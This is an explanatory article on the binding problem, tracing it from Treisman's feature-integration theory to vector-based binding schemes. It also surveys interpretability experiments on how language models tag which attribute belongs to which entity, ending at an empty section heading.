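# How neural networks bind attributes to objects, and whether property features are object-independent

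## What is the binding problem, and what would make a property feature object-independent?

The binding problem is the question of how a system that registers several properties at once, such as colours and shapes, also records which of them belong to the same object. It began as a problem about human vision, and artificial neural networks that process text or images face it too. For example, a picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The pictures differ only in binding, which is the pairing of attributes (such as red) with entities (such as the square). A system that reports a blue square in the first picture has made a misbinding error, because it has assigned the circle's colour to the square.

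*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with two lists of 1s and 0s. The feature code has an entry for each property, which is 1 if anything in the scene has that property. The object code has an entry for each possible object, defined as a particular combination of properties, which is 1 if the scene contains that object. The two pictures have the same feature code but different object codes. If a coin toss decides which picture to show, the feature code carries no information about the outcome, while the object code carries one bit. Adding a red circle to the first picture also leaves the feature code unchanged, although the picture now has one more object.

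A related question is whether a network represents red in the same way whatever object is red. If it does, its feature for red is object-independent. A network that has learned such a feature from squares and cars can then apply it to an object it has never encountered in red. But because the feature is the same for a square and a circle, the feature alone doesn't show which of them is red.

### From human vision to artificial networks

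The best-known account of binding in people is the psychologist Anne Treisman's. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, and that focused attention then joins them into objects, one location at a time. In one experiment, six people searched cards for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so only the combination of colour and shape identified the target. Search time rose by about 60 milliseconds per item scanned, as one would expect if people checked the letters one by one. When a single feature identified the target, because it was a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

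On this theory, without focused attention, features are not tied to objects and may combine wrongly into "illusory conjunctions". Treisman and Schmidt looked for such errors in a 1982 paper, reprinted as *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (2012). Henderson and McClelland (2020) describe one of the experiments in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. People briefly saw four coloured shapes with a black digit on either side. They had to report the digits first and then a shape that a cue picked out afterwards. To allow for guessing, Treisman and Schmidt compared how often people named a property of one of the other shapes with how often they named a property that appeared nowhere on the display. People named properties of the other shapes more often, but this difference disappeared when there was no digit task.

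Later researchers have disputed the explanation more than the errors themselves. Henderson and McClelland attributed many of the errors to crowding, the interference between items that are close together. For items farther apart, they found that the target letter's position relative to the digits mattered a great deal, while the position of the letter whose colour was wrongly assigned to it hardly mattered. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which attention spreads over both letters. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that errors at the centre of gaze occur because identifying the digits and letters together is too complex a task.

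The ambiguity arises whether or not Treisman's theory is right. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, point out that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to orientation regardless of colour, and others to colour regardless of shape. This causes no ambiguity when only one object is in view. But when two bars fall inside the region covered by both a neuron for "vertical" and a neuron for "dark", both neurons may be active whether or not a single bar is both vertical and dark. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call the same ambiguity in artificial networks the "superposition catastrophe". If the units for red, green, apple and pear are all active, the input could be a red apple beside a green pear or a green apple beside a red pear.

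### Activations, and how researchers read and change them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called its activation vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds information from some tokens' vectors to others, in proportions the network computes separately for each input. Information about "red" can reach the position of "square" this way. Attention in language models has little in common with Treisman's focused attention except the name, since it runs at every token in parallel.

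Two other kinds of model take images as input. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. A vision-language model (VLM) generates text answers to questions about an image. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. An image encoder produces a sequence of vectors, a projection layer maps them into the space the language model uses for words, and the language model processes image and text tokens together. In the three VLMs they studied, a 448-by-448-pixel image became 256 tokens.

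Much research on these vectors starts from the idea that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector as a weighted sum, x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction for one feature and each a gives its strength. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the inner product of x with v₁ recovers a₁. But a plain sum doesn't depend on order, so red + square + blue + circle is the same vector as red + circle + blue + square. A network that stored only this sum would lose the binding, though a richer code can preserve it.

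Three tools recur in the experiments. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activation vectors; in CLIP, the text vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" can serve as a ready-made one. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, for instance from "the square is red" into "the square is blue", to see whether the answer changes with it. Steering adds or exchanges directions in the activations. Savietto and colleagues take the part of a token's vector h that lies along the unit direction for colour A and move it onto the unit direction for colour B:

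h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that any later layer uses it, or uses it along the direction that the probe found. Savietto and colleagues tried to change the colour that VLMs reported for objects in 60 photographs. Directions from probes succeeded in 3.7% of attempts in two of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. Directions that came from averaging the activations for each colour and subtracting the overall mean succeeded in 84.7% and 95.7%. So both models did use colour information that steering could reach, and the probes had settled on the wrong direction for it. (In the third model, InternVL2.5, the probe directions did much better, at 61.1%.)

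Wattenberg and Viégas suggest one way this can happen. If a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it, a property of the earlier token appears along a new direction. A probe may learn this direction because it predicts the property well, even though the model's output depends mainly on the original direction. Their example is hypothetical, but it shows that the best direction for predicting a property can differ from the best one for controlling it.

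### Splitting an object's vector into parts

Object-independence has a precise meaning once there is a vector for every combination of colour and object. Write the vector for an object o of colour c as

h(c, o) = mean + colour vector(c) + object vector(o) + interaction term(c, o)

The mean is the average over all combinations. The colour vector for red is the average over all red things, minus the mean, and the object vector for square is the average over all squares, minus the mean. The interaction term is whatever remains. If it is zero for every combination, the code is additive, and red contributes the same vector to every object. An additive code can describe all 100 combinations of 10 colours and 10 shapes with 20 vectors and the mean.

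Here is a miniature case with two colours, two shapes and two numbers per vector.

| | Red square | Blue square | Red circle | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero interaction | (8, 6) | (2, 6) | (8, 2) | (2, 2) |
| With interaction | (8, 7) | (2, 5) | (8, 1) | (2, 3) |

In both rows, the mean is (5, 4), the vector for red is (3, 0) and the vector for square is (0, 2). Blue and circle have the same vectors with the signs reversed. In the upper row, every entry is exactly the sum of the mean, its color vector and its shape vector. For example, the red square is at (5, 4) + (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (8, 6). In the lower row, the red square and the blue circle equal that sum plus (0, 1), and the other two entries equal it plus (0, −1). Changing blue to red there moves a square by (6, 2) and a circle by (6, −2).

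In the same example, object-independence conflicts with binding. Suppose a network sums the vectors of the two objects in a scene. Without the interaction term, a red square and a blue circle sum to (10, 8), and so do a red circle and a blue square, so the sum can't distinguish the two scenes. With the term, the sums are (10, 10) and (10, 6), which can be told apart. The term that makes the red feature depend on the object is therefore the only thing that preserves the binding here. A network that keeps its objects at separate tokens doesn't have this conflict, which is strongest when everything has to fit into a single vector.

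Real networks can be partly additive, with some interaction term left over. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measure the share of the variation between vectors that the additive part accounts for, so a score of 1 means there is no interaction term. Image encoders scored 0.4 to 0.6, above a random baseline but well below 1.

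### Three tests that can disagree

One test is whether a colour probe trained on some objects also works on others. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalization. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts it with ordinary cross-validation, which tests the probe on new trials from the same conditions it was trained on. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* applies the test to two colours, two shapes and two widths, averaging over 36 ways of dividing the eight combinations between training and testing.

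Another test, parallelism, checks whether the vector for a red square minus that for a blue square points in the same direction as the vector for a red circle minus that for a blue circle. The remaining test is causal and checks whether adding the colour difference from one object to the vector for another makes the model output the new colour.

With zero interaction, the miniature case passes the first two tests perfectly, and adding the blue-to-red shift from squares to the blue circle gives exactly the red circle. In the lower row of the table, the tests disagree. A probe that separates the two squares as widely as possible classifies a vector (x, y) as red when 3x + y exceeds 21. The red circle scores 25 and the blue circle 9, so the probe transfers perfectly to circles. Yet the colour differences for squares and circles are 37 degrees apart, far from parallel. Tripling the interaction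 term puts them at right angles, and the probe from the squares then classifies both circles as blue. But x alone still separates red from blue for all four objects, and a probe trained on squares and circles together could find this, so high accuracy on familiar objects is weak evidence for object-independence.

Conversely, a colour probe can fail to transfer even when the colour difference is the same for every shape. Suppose shape and colour vary along the same axis without interacting, so that a red square has the value 12, a blue square 6, a red circle 4 and a blue circle −2. Red and blue differ by 6 for both shapes, but a probe with its threshold midway between the squares, at 9, calls both circles blue. Uselis and colleagues therefore require right angles between the directions of different properties as well as additivity. They proved that both are necessary for reliable transfer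 to every combination, for two-valued properties and linear probes under standard training.

Transfer can even fall below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a classifier that learned to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen. It scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the person chose to pursue and 0.32 on the prey not chosen, where chance is 0.5, because the left-right axis was reversed for the unchosen prey. A decoder can therefore get most answers wrong even when two representations are related in a regular way.

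The result of a steering test also depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. In the lower row of the table, adding the squares' colour difference (6, 2) to the blue circle gives (8, 5), which is closer to the red square at (8, 7) than to the red circle at (8, 1). A model asked only for the colour might well answer "red", and the test would count as a success even though the intervention had also pushed the shape towards a square. Adding the average colour difference over both shapes, (6, 0), gives (8, 3), which is closer to the red circle because averaging cancels the interaction term. Success with an averaged vector is therefore weaker evidence of object-independence than success with a vector from a single object. Failure is also ambiguous, because the direction may be the same for every object while the model's answer depends on another layer or on tokens that the experimenter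 didn't change.

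## How could a vector record that red belongs to the square?

In the miniature example, both scenes had the same sum when the interaction term was zero. The same happens in every additive code. Write I(c, o) for the interaction term of colour c and object o. A red square and a blue circle sum to

2 × mean + red + blue + square + circle + I(red, square) + I(blue, circle)

In the swapped scene, with a red circle and a blue square, the total is

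2 × mean + red + blue + square + circle + I(red, circle) + I(blue, square)

Only the interaction terms differ, so if they are all zero, no later layer can tell the scenes apart.

Conversely, any nonzero interaction term makes at least one pair of swapped scenes distinguishable. If swapping two objects' colours never changed the total, then I(c, o) would equal I(c, o′) + I(c′, o) − I(c′, o′) for every c′ and o′. Interaction terms average to zero over all colours and over all objects, so averaging the right-hand side over every c′ and o′ gives zero, and every I(c, o) would have to be zero.

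This assumes that both objects have equal weight. If the network gave one object double weight, red and square would both have strength 2 while blue and circle would have strength 1, and the matching strengths would show which properties belong together. But a faint red on the heavily weighted object could then be mistaken for a property of the other object.

### A unit for every combination

The most direct way to create interaction terms is to give each combination its own unit. With units for red square, blue square, red circle and blue circle, in that order, the original scene is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the swapped scene is (0, 1, 1, 0). The drawback is that 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 textures then need 1,000 units, rather than the 30 needed with one unit per property. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, asks whether a network would set aside a neuron for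 "big, yellow, Volkswagen" in advance or create one on the fly.

Using units for pairs of properties takes fewer units, 300 for the same example, and is enough for any scene with two objects, but it can fail with four. A red striped square, a red dotted circle, a blue striped circle and a blue dotted square activate the same pair units as the same four objects with stripes and dots exchanged. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* proposes another way to reduce the number of units: each unit responds to many conjunctions to different degrees, and the pattern over all the units identifies the combination.

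With one unit per combination of colour and shape, the colour vector depends on the object. Going from blue to red changes one pair of units for a square and a different pair for a circle, so the two changes are at right angles and a colour probe trained on squares doesn't transfer to circles. The code keeps each object's colour separate, but it fails on combinations that have no trained unit. Noise can also activate the wrong unit, making the network detect an entire object that isn't there.

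### Multiplying vectors together

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed building conjunctions from reusable vectors. One vector represents a value, or filler, and another represents the role it fills. Their tensor product, written ⊗, is a grid of numbers containing the product of each filler entry with each role entry. For example, colours can be the fillers and shapes the roles, with red = (3, 1), blue = (1, 2), square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1).

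| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Red ⊗ square | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Blue ⊗ circle | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Sum of these two | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Sum for the swapped scene | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |

We can recover the square's colour from the original scene by taking the inner product of each row with the square's vector, which gives 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing both results by 2, the squared length of that vector, gives (3, 1), which is red. The same steps with the circle's vector give (1, 2), which is blue.

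The binding is in the right column, which is red minus blue in the original scene and blue minus red in the swapped one. The left column, (4, 3), is red plus blue in both. In general, if c̄ and ō are the average colour and shape vectors, the grid c ⊗ o includes a colour vector, (c − c̄) ⊗ ō, and an interaction term, (c − c̄) ⊗ (o − ō). So red makes the same contribution to every object only to the extent that ō is nonzero. The filler vector for red is always the same, but a network has to unbind it before using it.

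Recovery was exact here because the two shape vectors are at right angles. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), but in general it requires a special unbinding vector for each role. If the network uses the role vector itself, the result also contains some of the other fillers. Let square be (1, 0) and rectangle (0.8, 0.6). In a scene with a red square and a blue rectangle, multiplying by the square's vector returns red plus 0.8 times blue. The typical error is therefore a blend with another object's colour, and it is worst for objects with similar roles. The unbinding vector (1, −4/3) removes the blue completely, but it is 1.67 times as long as the square's vector, so it amplifies noise.

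Multiplication helps only with the right roles. If red fills the role "colour" and square fills the role "shape", the total for the scene is

red ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape + blue ⊗ colour + circle ⊗ shape

which is the same after a swap. Smolensky gives the equivalent case for letters. With first and second position as roles, the pairs ab and cd have the same total as ad and cb. Using the neighbouring letter as the role removes the ambiguity, just as using the shape does for colours.

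The grid is also large. Two vectors of 100 numbers produce 10,000, and binding a third property of the same size produces a million. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compressed the grid back to the length of the original vectors by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. This is circular convolution:

(a ⊛ b)ⱼ = Σₖ aₖ bⱼ₋ₖ, with positions counted in a circle

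Take square = (1, 1, 1, −1), circle = (1, 1, −1, 1), red = (1, 0, 0, 0) and blue = (0, 0, 1, 0). Then square ⊛ red is (1, 1, 1, −1) and circle ⊛ blue is (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their sum is t = (0, 2, 2, 0), whereas a blue square and a red circle give (2, 0, 0, 2). To find the square's colour from t, the network computes Σₖ squareₖ tⱼ₊ₖ for each position j. This gives (4, 4, 0, 0), or (1, 1, 0, 0) after division by 4, which is red plus an unwanted term, (0, 1, 0, 0), from the blue circle.

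A clean-up step then picks the stored colour closest to the result. The result's inner product is 1 with red and 0 with blue, so the answer is red. But if the network also stored green as (0, 1, 0, 0), green would match equally well, and the network might report green. That would not be misbinding, because neither object is green.

With long random vectors, the noise left over from decoding rarely resembles any known item. Plate calculated that a vector of 512 numbers can hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. By Plate's capacity formula, the chance of any decoding error is about one in a thousand, and storing six pairs at the same error rate takes about 940 numbers. Similar items are easier to confuse. In a simulation of the sentence "Mark ate the fish", the vector recovered for the eater had an inner product of 0.62 with Mark and 0.47 with John, whose vector shares Mark's features for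 being a person.

The colour is harder to detect in a holographic code than in the example's grid. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025), which still uses Plate's method, describes the bound vector as dissimilar to both inputs. A probe pointing along red therefore gives a reading close to zero on red ⊛ square. If the bound vector needs to resemble its filler, Plate's remedy is to add some of the plain filler vector back in.

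### Tags and slots

A simpler option is to add the same tag to both members of a pair. Suppose each property has its own token, and the three numbers in its vector stand for colour, shape and tag. For the red square, red is (1, 0, 1) and square is (0, 1, 1). For the blue circle, blue is (−1, 0, 2) and circle is (0, −1, 2). A later layer can find the square's colour by looking for a colour token with the tag 1. As long as the tag is at right angles to the direction for red, that direction stays the same, so colour remains object-independent. If two tags are too similar, the network may retrieve the other object's colour, which is misbinding in the strict sense. Language models appear to use tags of this kind, known as binding IDs.

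Adding tags works only while the tokens remain separate. The four vectors above have the same sum, (0, 0, 6), as those of the swapped scene. To keep the binding in a single vector, we have to multiply the properties by the tag instead. Plate suggests doing this for a red circle and a blue triangle by convolving each object's vector with its own role vector before adding the results.

Giving each object its own slot avoids the problem without any tag. In the additive row of the earlier miniature table, the red square was (8, 6) and the blue circle was (2, 2). Placed end to end, they form (8, 6, 2, 2), while the swapped scene forms (8, 2, 2, 6). This is the simplest form of the tensor product, because a role vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere copies the filler into one block. Each additional slot takes more storage, and the network needs a way to assign objects to slots.

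Greff and colleagues compare several ways of assigning objects to slots. If all slots are interchangeable, the network must keep them from all representing the same object. If each slot is tied to an image position, an object that moves may change slots, and two objects at one position share a vector, where an additive code again doesn't record which property belongs to which object. If each slot is tied to a category, it can't hold two objects of that category. The network is therefore likely to miss objects when the slots run out and to swap properties when two objects share a slot.

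Colour is object-independent in such a code if the network processes every slot with the same weights, but red in one slot and red in another are still different directions in the joined vector. The slots can also share the same dimensions. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code r = Ax + By, where x and y are the vectors of two objects and A and B are fixed matrices. If A and B are random rotations, they map the features of x and y to nearly perpendicular directions, so a vector with as many dimensions as x can hold both objects, though each further object adds interference.

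### Synchronised firing

Binding by synchrony uses the timing of activity as well as its strength. Units for properties of the same object are active at the same moments, and at different moments from units for other objects. *The What and Why of Binding* traces the idea to papers from 1970 and 1974 and credits von der Malsburg with its full formulation in 1981.

Some artificial networks imitate this with complex numbers, z = a·e^(iφ), where a is a unit's strength and φ is its phase, or position in the cycle. If the red square has phase 0° and the blue circle has phase 180°, the units for red, blue, square and circle hold (1, −1, 1, −1). In the swapped scene, with a blue square and a red circle, they hold (1, −1, −1, 1). Colour remains object-independent because the same unit represents red in every object and only its phase changes.

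Greff and colleagues point out that synchrony has trouble when two objects share a property. If a red square has phase 0° and a red circle has phase 180°, a unit that adds the two signals gets 1 − 1 = 0, and the signal for red is lost. A lecture note, *Binding by Synchrony*, objects that the mechanism supports only a few bindings and loses them when the neurons stop firing.

The phases can also fail to separate. According to *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026), standard coupled oscillators often fall into a single phase, which leaves only the plain sum, so any property could belong to any object. In other cases a larger object suppresses a smaller one, which then disappears from the representation. The paper's own network settled into alternating phases in simulations with two simple shapes, a much easier setting than a photograph. *GASPnet* (2025)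 describes a convolutional network that synchronises phases across all its layers, meant to prevent illusory conjunctions.

### Generalisation and the search for features

Greff and colleagues argue that poor binding is the underlying reason neural networks generalise less well than people. Training fixes a network's weights, which largely determine how information flows through it. The network can still avoid confusing objects by learning features specific to each one, but then what it learns about red squares doesn't carry over to red circles, and it can't compare their colours in a common format. To handle new combinations, it needs shared features and a way of keeping objects apart that doesn't depend on what the objects are.

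The code with one unit per combination shows that the trade-off is real, but the claim about causes is harder to establish. Greff and colleagues cite networks that struggled with held-out combinations of attributes and with systematic rules of language, but training data with too few combinations could produce the same failures. Their 2020 survey also counts self-attention models, a family that includes current language models, among the networks with slots, so the argument applies to those models only if they use their slots badly.

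How a network encodes pairs also affects which features researchers find in its activations. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. If a network stores pairs as x + Ay, the tool should find each feature twice, once as v and once as Av. They call these duplicates "echo features". With 1,000 underlying features, that makes 2,000 directions. A compressed tensor product could produce up to a million, one for each ordered pair, and many pairs would be too rare to find. For example, the tool may detect "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture".

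Tags only have to differ from one another within an input, so they could be effectively random from one input to the next. A probe or an autoencoder would then have no recurring direction to learn.

Wattenberg and Viégas present all this as conjecture based on idealised cases, but they propose a test. Finding a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates would be strong evidence for echo features. Without such a test, if an autoencoder finds several directions for red, we can't tell whether the network mixes red with particular objects or stores the same red in several slots.

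## How do language models mark which attribute goes with which entity?

Language models keep the words of a passage at separate tokens, so adding matching tags to an entity and its attribute is enough to pair them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do something close to this. In their main task, CAPITALS, the entities are people and the attributes are countries. The model reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand, then has to name the city where one of them lives. Because the pairing changes from passage to passage, the model has to record it in its activations and can't have stored it in its weights during training.

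Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model gives each entity-attribute pair an abstract label, called a binding ID. If Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1. The activations at "Alice" would then encode her name and ID 0, and those at "France" would encode the country and the same ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose ID matches his. In their notation, Γ_E(e, k) stands for the activations of entity e with ID k, and Γ_A(a, k) for those of attribute a with ID k. Neither expression includes the other member of the pair, so the activations at "France" shouldn't depend on whether Alice or Carol lives there.

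### Replacing and moving activations

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30b on two passages with different names and countries. Suppose the first places Alice in France and the second places Carol in Italy. They replaced the first passage's activations at "France" in every layer with the second's activations at "Italy". The model then gave the capital of Italy for Alice and still answered correctly for Bob. Replacing the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol" worked the same way, though they also had to move the activations at the next token, which carried part of the binding information. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered "Rome" for Carol and spread its probability about evenly over the candidate answers for Alice. They call activations "factorizable" when they can be swapped like this without breaking the binding. If the activations at "Italy"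 had encoded Carol's identity, the model should have had trouble connecting them to Alice.

Tags might still have been unnecessary, because the model could pair each name with the closest country. This is easy to check in LLaMA, because the attention operation in every layer rotates vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position, rather than the model adding position to the activation vector at the start. Changing the rotation makes a token appear elsewhere in the passage without changing its activations.

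Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names step by step until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. The answers hardly changed when the names moved, although either swap would have reversed them if the model paired names with countries by position. When the countries moved, the later one gained some probability, regardless of whom the question was about. They treated this as a general bias towards later tokens and corrected for it by taking each country's log probability and subtracting the median for countries in the same place in the passage. The accuracies they report include this correction.

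### Binding IDs as added vectors

The simplest way to combine a country with an ID is to add two vectors:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Here f_A(France) is the attribute's own vector and b_A(0) is its tag. The entity's tag, b_E(0), may differ from b_A(0), as long as later layers can match the two.

This method can measure only the differences between tags, because adding a constant to every f_A and subtracting it from every b_A leaves their sums unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activations of first-mentioned countries from those of second-mentioned countries and averaged over 500 samples. The countries' own vectors cancel in the average, which leaves Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). The same calculation for names gives Δ_E.

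If the code is additive, adding Δ_A to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their tags, so that the model pairs Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. The table shows LLaMA-30b's accuracy, where an answer counts as correct if it matches the original passage.

| Change to the activations | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
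| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model chose the other country rather than guessing. In the fourth row, a second intervention restored the original answers. This is the strongest evidence that the interventions did not work by damaging the activations, since a second one would then have made the results worse.

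Exchanging the tags also affects answers that need a further reasoning step. In a harder version of the task, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust and so on, then asks for one person's favourite colour. The larger LLaMA-65b got 73% and 79% right for the two people. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 28% when either set of tags was exchanged, and returned to 71% and 77% when both were.

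LLaMA-13b can use many vectors as binding IDs, not just a fixed set, provided that they lie in the right subspace and aren't too similar. Feng and Steinhardt gave the second pair in a passage the same IDs as the first, so that the model could only guess which country went with which name. They then added one offset to the first name and country and another to the second, choosing both from a plane that contains the differences between the first three IDs. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two offsets were close together and became high when they were far apart. This held for points both between the original IDs and well outside them.

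Tags from one task also work in another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt used CAPITALS passages with three people, erased the differences between the tags, and added back differences measured elsewhere. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Source of the tags | What its passages look like | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Each person in a separate sentence | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | All the names, then all the countries, then "respectively" | 0.87 |
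| FRUITS | People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | People and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| No tags | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

The PARALLEL result shows that the tag doesn't only mark which sentence a word is in. Feng and Steinhardt had expected trouble with BIOS because its attributes span many tokens and their method alters only single ones. SHAPES is closest to the example of the red square and the blue circle, but it treats the colour as the entity and the shape as the attribute, with questions like "Which shape is colored green?"

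Researchers found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and swapping these IDs worked more reliably in the larger models.

### Is a binding ID just an order number?

In CAPITALS, the first name always belongs with the first country. Δ_A is the average activation for the second country minus the average for the first, so it may encode only word order rather than which country goes with which name.

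Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a signal of the order in which a passage introduces entities, which they call the ordering ID. Their passages put seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M." They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question "Box Z contains the" and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the passage introduced the boxes.

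Moving the activations for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. One step turned "coffee" into "stone", and two steps turned it into "map", but three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, "coat". Averaged over many passages, though, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the passage. This moves all the boxes to later token positions without changing their order. The value along the order direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the number of added tokens.

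These results are compatible with position independence because order and position are stored in different places. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotation for "Alice", the model had already processed the passage, so any order number was already in the activations and moved with the name. Their experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't match names to countries by their location at the time of the question, but it doesn't show whether the tags began as a count.

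Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave language models lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", and asked about either Alice or Bob. Zhou compared the activations at the last token of the prompt for the two questions and averaged the difference over many lists. The resulting "ordinal vector" pointed in nearly the same direction for new names, with cosines of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the same two facts came in the opposite order, the vector reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. This suggests that the vector encodes the order of the facts, because a vector encoding Bob's identity would have stayed the same.

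Zhou then added ordinal vectors to questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen gave the answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random vectors almost never worked. Replacing the last token's activations with those for the intended question worked in 92% to 97% of cases in all three models. So the last token's activations determine the answer in Llama too, but a single ordinal vector shared across passages captures much less of the information that determines the answer in Llama than in Qwen.

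The models count by the order of facts, not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. Activations for questions about such cases were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in 99% of cases in Qwen and 96% in both Gemma and Llama. Steering vectors chosen by the order of facts gave the intended answer in 65% of cases in Qwen, 34% in Gemma and 12% in Llama, while vectors chosen by the order of names never did.

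Zhou measured lists of up to eight facts and found that neighbouring places were closer together later in the list. Steering could more easily reach places that were further from their nearest neighbour, and the first fact's place was the easiest to reach. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses similar tags, and suggests that misbinding should be more common among later facts than between the first fact and the others.

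Dai and colleagues' 2024 paper and Zhou's both examined activations in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags inside the passage. Finding an order code in the question doesn't prove that the tags in the passage consist of the same code.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, 2026) looked inside the passage and used facts with more structure. A typical passage begins "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm" and then gives the cities where Jose was born and lives now. Each city has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. Jose's current city, Berlin, is (2, 2) because Jose is the second person and current residence is the second relation. In Llama 3 8B, a regression recovered both numbers almost perfectly from two to five directions in a middle layer. The cities formed a rough grid when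 plotted along the best two directions.

The grid also affected the model's answers. When Dai and colleagues moved the activations at "Berlin" across this plane, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while random directions had little or no effect. Zhou found a similar two-part code in sentences such as "Alice loves Bob", where the activations for a question depended on both the fact and whether the question asked for the lover or the loved one.

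### Where order and binding come apart

A language model must use more than matching order numbers to link an object to its box. Dai and colleagues (2024) rewrote the box passages so that the objects and boxes were unrelated: there is an apple here, a Box E somewhere else, and a bell and a Box F scattered around. The order readings of the apple and Box E still corresponded almost as closely as before, so the model numbers the words whether or not they belong together.

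Other results suggest that the tags in a passage carry more than a running count. In one test of the grid, Dai and colleagues kept the first person's facts in their original order but shuffled those of the later people, so that a relation which came first for Sean could come third for Jose. The grid kept its overall shape, and a regression fitted to the shuffled passages predicted the original numbering well (an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). A relation's number thus depends on when the passage first introduced it, and a later attribute of that relation has the same number even if it appears at a different point in the sequence. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar readings, so the tag carries some information about content.

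In Feng and Steinhardt's plane of offsets, some of the offsets that worked were negative multiples of the differences between IDs, so they correspond to no position in a list. The model could still use them because the name and the country received corresponding offsets. One would expect this if later layers check whether two tags match, but not if they look up "first" or "second".

These results best fit an account in which the model assigns tags in order of appearance, then links an attribute to an entity when both have the same tag. A sharper test would use passages that introduce the people in one order and give their countries in the other, such as "Alice and Bob live abroad, Bob in France and Alice in Thailand". If the model only counted names and countries separately, it would pair the first name with the first country and wrongly place Alice in France.

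A model's activations can evidently contain an order number that the model doesn't use for binding alongside one that it does, so a probe may find the wrong one. *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a blog post by jackransome, describes preliminary experiments with Qwen3-14B on stories with up to six people. Probes identified a person's place in the order from the name token with 98% accuracy. Swapping the activations of two names along the probes' three main directions never changed the answer, but swapping them along three directions trained for this purpose changed it in 86% of cases.

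### Reading out who has what

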